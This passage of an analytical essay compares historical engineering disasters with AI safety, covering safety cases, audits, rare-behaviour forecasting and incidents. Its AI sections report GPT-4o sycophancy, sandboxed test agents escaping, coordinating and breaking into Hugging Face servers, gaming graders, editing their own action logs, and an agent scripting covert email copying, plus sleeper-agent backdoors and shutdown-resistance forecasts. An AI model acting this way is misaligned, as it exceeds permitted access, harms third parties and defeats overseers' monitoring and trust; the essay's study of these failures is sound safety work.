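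| Millennium Bridge | Swaying on other footbridges since 1972; other engineers | Partly | A test with a large crowd | Designers assumed that sideways pushes cancelled out |
| Volkswagen | The cheating software; its own engineers | Yes, to insiders | Road tests | Insiders hid it, and regulators relied on rollers |
| Aloha 243 | Cracked and corroded joints; Aloha, Boeing and the FAA | Yes, by 1987 | Inspecting every joint | The FAA required checks of only one pair |

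### The pattern and its exceptions

In eight of the 18 cases, somebody had a sign clear enough to justify a check, and in another six the sign was weaker or pointed only roughly at the harm. In the eight clear cases, people usually had an explanation that made the sign look harmless, such as naproxen's effect on the heart or the poor accuracy of Perkin-Elmer's other instruments, and missing information was seldom the main obstacle. They could have tested the explanation, but treated it as a reason not to test anything. The people most worried by the sign also often could not order a check, as with Hubble's opticians and the physicists who used the Therac-25.

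Volkswagen is an exception because nobody there misread the warning sign, so a better way of interpreting anomalies would not have helped. RotaShield is an exception because officials acted on the sign. They took five doubtful cases seriously enough to watch for more, and doctors stopped using the vaccine within about a year. The Comet showed no warning sign before the first crash near Italy, but fitting strain gauges would have been cheap. None of the cases clearly fits Perrow's account. Mars Polar Lander comes closest, because a jolt in the legs, a wiring mistake and a missing instruction combined to hide or cause the failure, but repeating one test would probably have exposed it.

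These proportions are weak evidence about accidents in general, because inquiries look for missed signs and all 18 cases ended badly. To learn how well a sign like foam hitting a shuttle's tiles predicts an accident, someone would also have to count similar signs that were not followed by one, and few organisations keep such a list.

Some of the classifications are disputed. Downer suggests that *Challenger* could count as an epistemic accident, because a complex machine always departs from predictions in many ways and engineers cannot know beforehand which departures matter. That reasonably describes the early erosion, but not the night before the launch, when engineers had identified cold as the danger and the data to support them already existed. The FAA lists a Comet that broke up after leaving Calcutta in May 1953 as the first of three structural failures. That breakup could have been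 a warning, but the aircraft had flown into a thunderstorm, and the inquiry at the time blamed the weather.

Other disputes arise because people overlook that a failure can be unforeseeable at first and foreseeable later. In 1930 nobody could have known that CFCs would harm the ozone layer, but by 1975 there was strong evidence that they would. Downer makes a similar point about the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which a tsunami overwhelmed in 2011. Its flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when engineers designed them, but he concedes that the science may have moved on before the accident. The design of the Aloha aircraft also rested on a belief that was reasonable in 1969, but by 1987 Boeing and the airline knew that the glued joints on other 737s had corroded and cracked.

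### Why the difference matters

When people dismissed a warning, more research would probably not have prevented the failure. They needed a way to get the warning checked. That may mean letting engineers who see a problem order a test themselves, or asking whoever wants to proceed to show that it is safe. After the Aloha accident, the FAA required airlines to run corrosion-control programmes, which was a remedy for neglect.

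Better reporting could not have caught failures that gave no warning. Somebody had to invent a measurement, as Needleman did when he used baby teeth to measure children's exposure to lead. The FAA also changed its design rules, so manufacturers must now show through full-scale tests that widespread cracking will not develop within an aircraft's planned life. Confusing such failures with dismissed warnings causes harm. An organisation that calls a dismissed warning unforeseeable will leave its reporting system unchanged. Punishing engineers for a reasonable belief will also discourage them from admitting the next mistake.

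The remaining option is to limit how much harm a failure can do before anyone notices it. If a product has gone through *n* uses without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/*n*, so the next 10*n* uses should cause no more than about 30 failures, whatever *n* is. A seller who expands in such steps can stop before the harm becomes very large. This works only if conditions stay the same, the harm appears quickly and 30 failures are tolerable. Expanding this way would have limited the damage from a vaccine like RotaShield, but not from leaded gasoline, whose effects took decades to recognise.

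It also doesn't help with a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe. Perrow thought the only certain way to prevent some accidents was not to build the systems that have them. That rule would be absurd if applied to everything, and Downer remarks that anyone who waited for engineers to settle every doubt about aircraft would never fly. But he also notes that a nuclear accident can cost more than a trillion dollars, so a degree of uncertainty acceptable in an airliner may be unacceptable in a reactor.

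## Practices that found hidden failures before a disaster

Flaws that people find in time get less attention because accident inquiries study the ones that people missed. Larger vaccine trials and fuzzing can find hidden flaws when testers already know what kind of failure to look for. The engineer of a New York skyscraper found a flaw in the building after a student asked about a kind of wind that the building code did not mention.

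### Citicorp Center

In 1978, a year after the 59-storey Citicorp Center opened in Manhattan, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that a storm could blow it down. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the tower stood on four nine-storey columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Forty-eight diagonal braces behind the outer wall carried the force of the wind to the columns.

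New York's building code required engineers to check only winds that hit a face of the building squarely. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the magazine article that made the story public, reports that the student's question led LeMessurier to calculate the effect of winds hitting a corner. These winds increased the strain in half of the braces by 40%. Welded joints could have taken the extra load, but he had recently learned that the steel contractor had used bolts instead.

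The bolts had to resist only the amount by which the wind's pull on a joint exceeded the compression from the building's weight. Suppose the pull is 100 and the compression is 75, so the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40%, to 140, the bolts must carry 65, which is 160% more, the same increase LeMessurier found. His New York office had also classified the braces as trusses, not columns, which exempted the bolts from a standard safety factor.

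From wind-tunnel data and weather records, he calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint would occur about once every 16 years. A 410-ton concrete block near the top of the tower damped its swaying and would reduce that to once every 55 years, but the damper needed electricity, and a storm might cut the power.

LeMessurier told his insurers, the architect, Citicorp and the city. Welders worked from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. for about two months, attaching two-inch steel plates over more than 200 joints. On 1 September, before they had finished, Hurricane Ella headed for New York, then turned out to sea. With a one-in-16 chance of collapse each year, the expected loss on the $175 million building was about $11 million a year. The repair was estimated to cost at most $8 million, so it was worth making even without counting the people inside.

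Citicorp announced that its engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". Kremer, in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case*, objects that residents and workers in the 156 blocks covered by the evacuation plan knew nothing about it, and that other engineers could not learn from the mistake until 1995. Two of LeMessurier's senior colleagues told Kremer that the firm had considered corner winds early in the design and decided they did not matter. One of them said he had discussed the change to bolts with LeMessurier at the time.

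The student's part is also uncertain. Diane Hartley, an engineering student who had asked about corner winds, never spoke to LeMessurier. According to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*, she spoke to a junior member of his staff and only learned years later, from a documentary, what had followed. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a recent book on the case, describes a second student, who studied architecture.

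### Whether the tower was in danger

Forty years later, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) questioned whether corner winds had been a threat at all. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, calculated the forces at every instant of a simulated storm from pressure measurements on a model of a similar tower. Peak forces in the legs were 20% to 30% lower in corner winds than in face winds. The researchers did not have Citicorp's own wind-tunnel data, and their model represented a tower in open country, without the neighbouring buildings.

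Duthinh later saw the original data and explains in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* that computers in 1978 could not follow all the forces through time. The engineers apparently treated a corner wind as two face winds blowing at full strength together, which doubled the calculated stress in some braces. The forces on the two faces do not actually peak at the same moment.

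Duthinh cites a current American standard under which engineers apply two face loads together, each at 75% of its full strength. If both loads affect a brace equally, its load is 50% higher than in a face wind, more than the 40% increase that alarmed LeMessurier. NIST's *Blown Away* concludes that the Citicorp tower was safe in corner winds if its engineers had designed it safely for face winds. The bolts lacked a safety factor, which is a reason to doubt that the engineers did.

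Even if the alarm was false, LeMessurier could not have known it in 1978, and a false alarm cost far less than a collapse.

### Near misses at nuclear plants and in the air

On 24 September 1977 a steam generator at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its water supply. Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, told investigators that a false signal had shut a valve, according to a transcript held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve stuck open. Derivan, the plant's shift supervisor during the event, says in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the Three Mile Island accident began in almost exactly the same way 18 months later.

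At both plants, the operators cut back the emergency pumps because a misleading gauge led them to think the reactor had plenty of cooling water. The Davis-Besse operators discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, and their reactor had little heat to remove because it was running at only about 9% of full power. At Three Mile Island, the reactor was close to full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

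In November 1977 Kelly suggested in a memo that Babcock & Wilcox warn its customers. Devanney says in *A Little Background*, an opinionated blog post, that the department responsible for operator training rebuffed Kelly, and that a colleague there told him the operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. In sworn testimony held by the NRC, Dunn confirmed that his and Kelly's concern came from Davis-Besse. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the accident happened in March 1979.

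The National Academy of Engineering reports that the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor Program that summer. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, traces the program partly to a review committee's report from September 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts rank each event by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong.

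This lets analysts estimate the rate of an accident that has not happened. Suppose reactors have run for 500 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 6 per 1,000 reactor-years. If analysts find ten events in that period that each had a 1 in 100 chance of damaging the core, they would expect 0.1 meltdowns, or 0.2 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is one-thirtieth of the upper limit. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities the analysts give to the remaining safeguards, and a common-cause failure could defeat several safeguards at once.

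The programme's first report, published by the NRC in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated a rate of about 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Since the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, although even the lower rate implied about seven. Either the plants became much safer after that accident or the estimate was too high.

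The programme also records signs that led to nothing, which most organisations do not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts screened 63,005 events from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, and 26 had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

A 1974 crash showed the aviation industry the danger of keeping a warning inside one company. That December, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots.

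In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs it because pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

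### Submarines after the Thresher

The American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. It later told Congress that the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 similar joints with ultrasound and found 14% of them substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had about 400 substandard joints, but the shipyard did not test the rest.

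The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep water out or bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. The Navy must have records proving that each of these parts meets its specification, and a missing test result or signature counts as a defect. Separate offices control the schedule, the technical standards and the compliance checks, so a manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement alone, as Mulloy did with the shuttle's launch constraint.

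*Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, presents SUBSAFE as a model for AI developers because the Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had not been certified, but this is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it looks because nobody has established why it sank. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years, and at that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now. Submarines have also improved in other ways since 1963, so SUBSAFE probably does not deserve all the credit.

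### How airliners became safe

SUBSAFE works because the Navy knows which parts must not fail. Airliners also had to become safe against failures that nobody had thought of. Their critical systems now fail less than once in a billion hours, a rate too low for any test to establish. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that manufacturers achieved this reliability by investigating accidents and close calls for decades and correcting whatever they found. Each tenfold improvement requires engineers to deal with events ten times as rare, and eventually the tests and models no longer include them.

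This method needs many units in service. Suppose a type of airliner has a flaw that causes an incident about once in a million flying hours. If airlines fly the type for a combined two million hours a year, they will see about two incidents a year. A single aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would run for more than 300 years, on average, before its first incident.

The industry, at least, must also be able to survive the failures. A crash may kill everyone on board, but other aircraft keep flying and investigators usually have wreckage to examine.

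Finally, the design must change slowly. If the manufacturer replaced the design in the example every three months, the flaw would have a 61% chance of causing no incident before the replacement arrived. Lessons from the old design also might not apply to the new one. Downer says manufacturers delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies for this reason.

Downer adds that regulators cannot fully enforce these habits. They can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but someone has to judge whether a design counts as new. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Downer worried less about the bolts, which Boeing could easily fix, than about what the mistake suggested about the company's willingness to make costly choices whose benefits appear decades later. His explanation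 is historical, and engineering analysis improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much the habits and the analysis each contributed.

### What AI proposals borrow

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply these practices to AI, although it is disputed whether AI meets the conditions that made airliners safe.

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the AI version omits most of what made the original useful. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers must also show how their decisions from the start of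 the design reduced each hazard, and they keep revising the argument until the aircraft leaves service.

Other critics doubt the method itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building a case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what its writers already believed. This happened with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

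Outside audits address a different weakness, that the developer usually writes and judges its own argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine leading AI companies, with access to confidential information and staff. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, a regulator relying on an audit could be in much the same position as the officials who had to accept Volkswagen's explanations.

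Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a formality, and that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The company being audited would often pay the auditor, as banks paid the rating agencies, so they recommend rules against shopping for a lenient auditor and a body to oversee the auditors.

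*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes twelve measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and uses them to assess the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. One measure scores how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster.

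Rabanser and colleagues' measures deliberately leave out attacks by opponents and whether a model's aims are right. An agent that pursued the wrong aim in the same way every time would get a perfect consistency score. They also keep harmful actions out of the overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Incident reporting for AI is at an early stage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Aviation's system also collects reports of minor slips from the people who made them, and protects those people when they report. Kelly's memo about Davis-Besse concerned an event that had harmed nobody, so a rule limited to serious incidents might not have covered it. Ranking AI near misses as the NRC ranks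 its precursors would also require estimating how likely each remaining safeguard was to fail, and developers have little data to base this on.

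## Which features of the cases reappear in AI alignment

AI developers have little data on near misses, but since 2025 they have published accounts of several real failures, which can be compared with the older cases. An AI failure matches an older one closely if the same mechanism produced both. The match is partial if an important part of the mechanism differs, and only verbal if the same words describe two different things.

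### Small tests before very large use

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, the messages people send it, but a popular model answers billions a day. If a model passes 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean up to three million failures at a billion prompts a day. This closely resembles drug testing, where the same arithmetic applies. Unlike drug companies, though, AI testers can measure how near the model came to failing each test it passed.

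Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast harms that had not yet appeared. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a request for instructions to make a poison gas may get a refusal nearly every time and a useful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of that useful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by collecting many answers to the prompt. For one exact answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model computes for every word it might write.

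Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. They assume that for large *n*

ln(1/*n*) = *a*·*Q*(*n*) + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of prompts they expect in real use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

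Under this formula, −ln *p* for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, which is a probability of about 0.017. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should therefore get the harmful answer about one time in 60. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

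To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, though mostly about very small probabilities.

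The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure people. Banks had the same trouble with the bell curve, which described their ordinary days far better than their worst ones.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or resist being switched off, using 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently on a real task.

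All these forecasts assume that the prompts in real use are of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change, or when attackers adjust their prompts to the model. Their method can therefore handle greater scale, but not a new environment like the flight path of Ariane 5. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the risk from any single prompt, though somebody still has to think of that prompt. Researchers steer the model towards harmful answers, which makes them common enough to count, and then correct for the steering.

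A long clean record also affects the people who rely on the system. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated good experience raises people's reliance on an AI system faster than the evidence justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance. The paper offers no new data, but the Therac-25 operator at Tyler had learned the same habit from a machine that often paused for trivial reasons.

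### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after it had reached all users.

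OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The automated test results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it launched the update.

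This closely resembles the Hubble case, where Perkin-Elmer's staff trusted the "certified" instrument over two rougher ones that showed the error. In both cases, the fault also improved the result on the trusted test. Perkin-Elmer's opticians shaped the mirror to suit the faulty instrument. OpenAI had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them, so a more sycophantic model could do better in an A/B test based on what users like.

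OpenAI had made several changes at once, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal in training, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, the makers of the Therac-25 removed the devices that had hidden a fault in an older machine.

Unlike Perkin-Elmer, OpenAI could correct its mistake quickly. It noticed the problem within two days of the launch and restored the old version about two days later. Iterative design worked here because the change was obvious. A smaller shift in the same direction might have lasted much longer, since the A/B test results would still have looked good and OpenAI had no other measure of it. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the metrics are good.

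### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access and had to exploit a software flaw, then return a hidden string of characters as proof. Some agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

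METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By then, agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject a string obtained by cheating.

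The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled earlier signs of trouble, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in its supporting software. OpenAI had also left off the safeguards it uses for customers, in order to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test.

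The agents' setup and their tasks also mattered. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the agents that drove the incident were set to reason for an exceptionally long time about each task. Many of their tasks seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

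OpenAI's technical report lists several signs that came before the attack, as well as the alert that exposed the agents' activity six days after it ended:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet, and an internal team saw an agent using a message board | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know how much it mattered |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
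| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed a shared service, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it | OpenAI closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, eight days after the break-in started |

What happened at OpenAI closely resembles the dismissed warnings in older cases. People who had seen the message board did not convey its importance to those who could act on it, as happened with Kelly's memo about Davis-Besse. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight makes that judgment easier, and the company does not say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But on 27 June the responders had already traced the alert to a particular test, and pausing one test would have caused little disruption.

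The triggers match only partly. The incident, like the deaths at Tyler, involved a lost protection and a more capable user. But the Therac-25's operator triggered the fault by accident while correcting a typing error, and Ariane 5's computer crashed on a number that came up in the rocket's normal flight. OpenAI's agents, without being asked, searched for a way out, as attackers search for flaws like Heartbleed. Testers cannot treat their list of the conditions a sandbox will meet as fixed if the system inside is looking for new ones.

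Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology and not a uniquely dangerous one, think the incident was mainly a security failure. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, but admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

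### Copies and safeguards that fail together

All copies of a model have the same training, so a situation that misleads one may mislead them all, just as the same oversized number shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units. Having more copies check one another's work may therefore add little safety.

The Hugging Face incident supports this only in part, because the copies did not all behave alike. Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. METR's figures do not show how common such refusals were, because some of the 1,200 agents were not using the board during the attack.

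Agents also influenced one another, which Ariane 5's guidance units could not do. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. This is closer to Kuran's model of protest, in which each person decides whether to join based on how many others have, than to two computers hitting the same error. A copy that would have behaved well alone may misbehave in a group.

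Companies also hope that if one safeguard misses a problem, another will catch it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether this is likely to work for alignment techniques. It starts with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same situations, all ten fail together 10% of the time. If the only overlap is a condition that arises 1% of the time and defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is still about 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures.

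Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are fairly cheap to add to current training. In the first, people rate the model's answers; in the second, another AI model does; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three:

- AI abilities improve very far or in sudden jumps.
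- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways when they meet new situations.

The more expensive or less developed techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate might expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the two systems collude. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. This method isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that learned to deceive early enough might fool it. Dung and Mai think combining the two would cover most of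 the conditions.

Neither method deals with the last condition, which threatens six of the seven techniques. The seventh, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies have little reason to build it.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning about each technique, not by experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent on a few entries, though not for the three cheap techniques. They do cite some experimental evidence, a 2024 study in which researchers led by Evan Hubinger trained a model to misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Three safeguards together failed to remove the flaw: training on human ratings, on examples of good behaviour, and against deliberately difficult prompts. The researchers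 had planted the flaw themselves, so the study does not show that such flaws arise naturally.

The risk of alignment techniques failing together is close in structure to older common-cause failures, especially that of mortgage securities. The safety of those securities depended on a correlation that nobody had the data to estimate, and nobody has measured how often alignment techniques fail together either.

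### Faults that training rewards

Wentworth argues that training on ratings removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they miss. The closest precedent is the software CDO managers used, which in effect searched for risks the rating agencies had missed.

OpenAI found something similar when it examined a training run that had contributed to the model behind the break-in. As the run continued, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and test code, probed the limits of their tools and passed messages to one another without permission. Some of this cheating earned rewards. One agent, assigned to recreate a software package, used an unknown flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. The grader checked only the result, not how the agent had produced it.

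There is some evidence that habits learned this way spread. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on a report in *Fortune*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers. The article also describes an analysis of OpenAI's July test by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so cheating could not lower its mark. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for what the agents did.

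Agents described their cheating openly in their written reasoning, which is evidence against Wentworth's claim. OpenAI has monitors that read this reasoning, but it had not run them on the July test. It says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, training had produced a fault that people could have seen if they had looked. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying the incident, so this misbehaviour was easier for them to detect than a new kind would be. METR also found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

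The match with the CDO software is close where a grader sees only results. Overall it is partial, because this evidence does not show that training teaches models to hide faults from people who look for them. The rewarded cheating shares little more than the word "cheating" with Volkswagen's, since Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, while OpenAI rewarded cheating by mistake. Evaluation awareness is a closer parallel to Volkswagen because it could make a model look safer in tests than it is.

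Repairing one fault may also create another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders hide in material a model reads. NASA made a similar mistake when it raised the pressure of its leak check to find bad seals and blew more holes in the putty. NASA could compare the damage at three pressures, whereas OpenAI had only one incident.

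## Where the precedents mislead about AI

The older cases look like recent AI failures partly because researchers picked both for having failed. They show that a product can pass every test and later cause a disaster, but not how often this happens. If companies release 1,000 products that pass every test and 18 later cause disasters, the failure rate is 1.8%. If they release 100,000 and 18 cause disasters, the rate is 0.018%, and the 18 case histories would be the same. To find the real rate, somebody would have to follow every product that passed, and inquiry reports cover only the ones that failed.

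The opposite error is to take comfort from technologies that turned out well. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear of AI to myths such as Prometheus, and noted that fire became a foundation of civilisation. The same year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a public debate that people had issued similar warnings about writing, the printing press and trains. These examples leave out the warnings that were right, such as those about airships and leaded gasoline. Fire and trains also killed many people before engineers learned to make them safer, so although their history is good evidence that people can learn from failures, it does little to show that the warnings were foolish.

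A fair count would include every warning about a new technology, whether or not it came true. Even that count would provide little evidence about AI unless AI is a typical new technology, which is the point in dispute.

### What makes AI easier to correct

De Havilland could not test the same Comet cabin twice under the same conditions, because the first test changed the metal. A language model is a file of numbers, so its developer can run identical copies through a million tests, each starting from the same state. If a copy misbehaves, the developer can replay the conversation with one sentence changed. Nobody could watch a space shuttle's O-rings during a launch, but researchers can record a model's activations as it runs.

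A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. CFCs, by contrast, will stay in the air for decades. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the model's files, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for optimism in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and argued that it is a tool people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expected most of the risk to come from using AI, not developing it, and thought people would adopt it slowly wherever mistakes had serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing had to be safe enough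 to justify a larger one.

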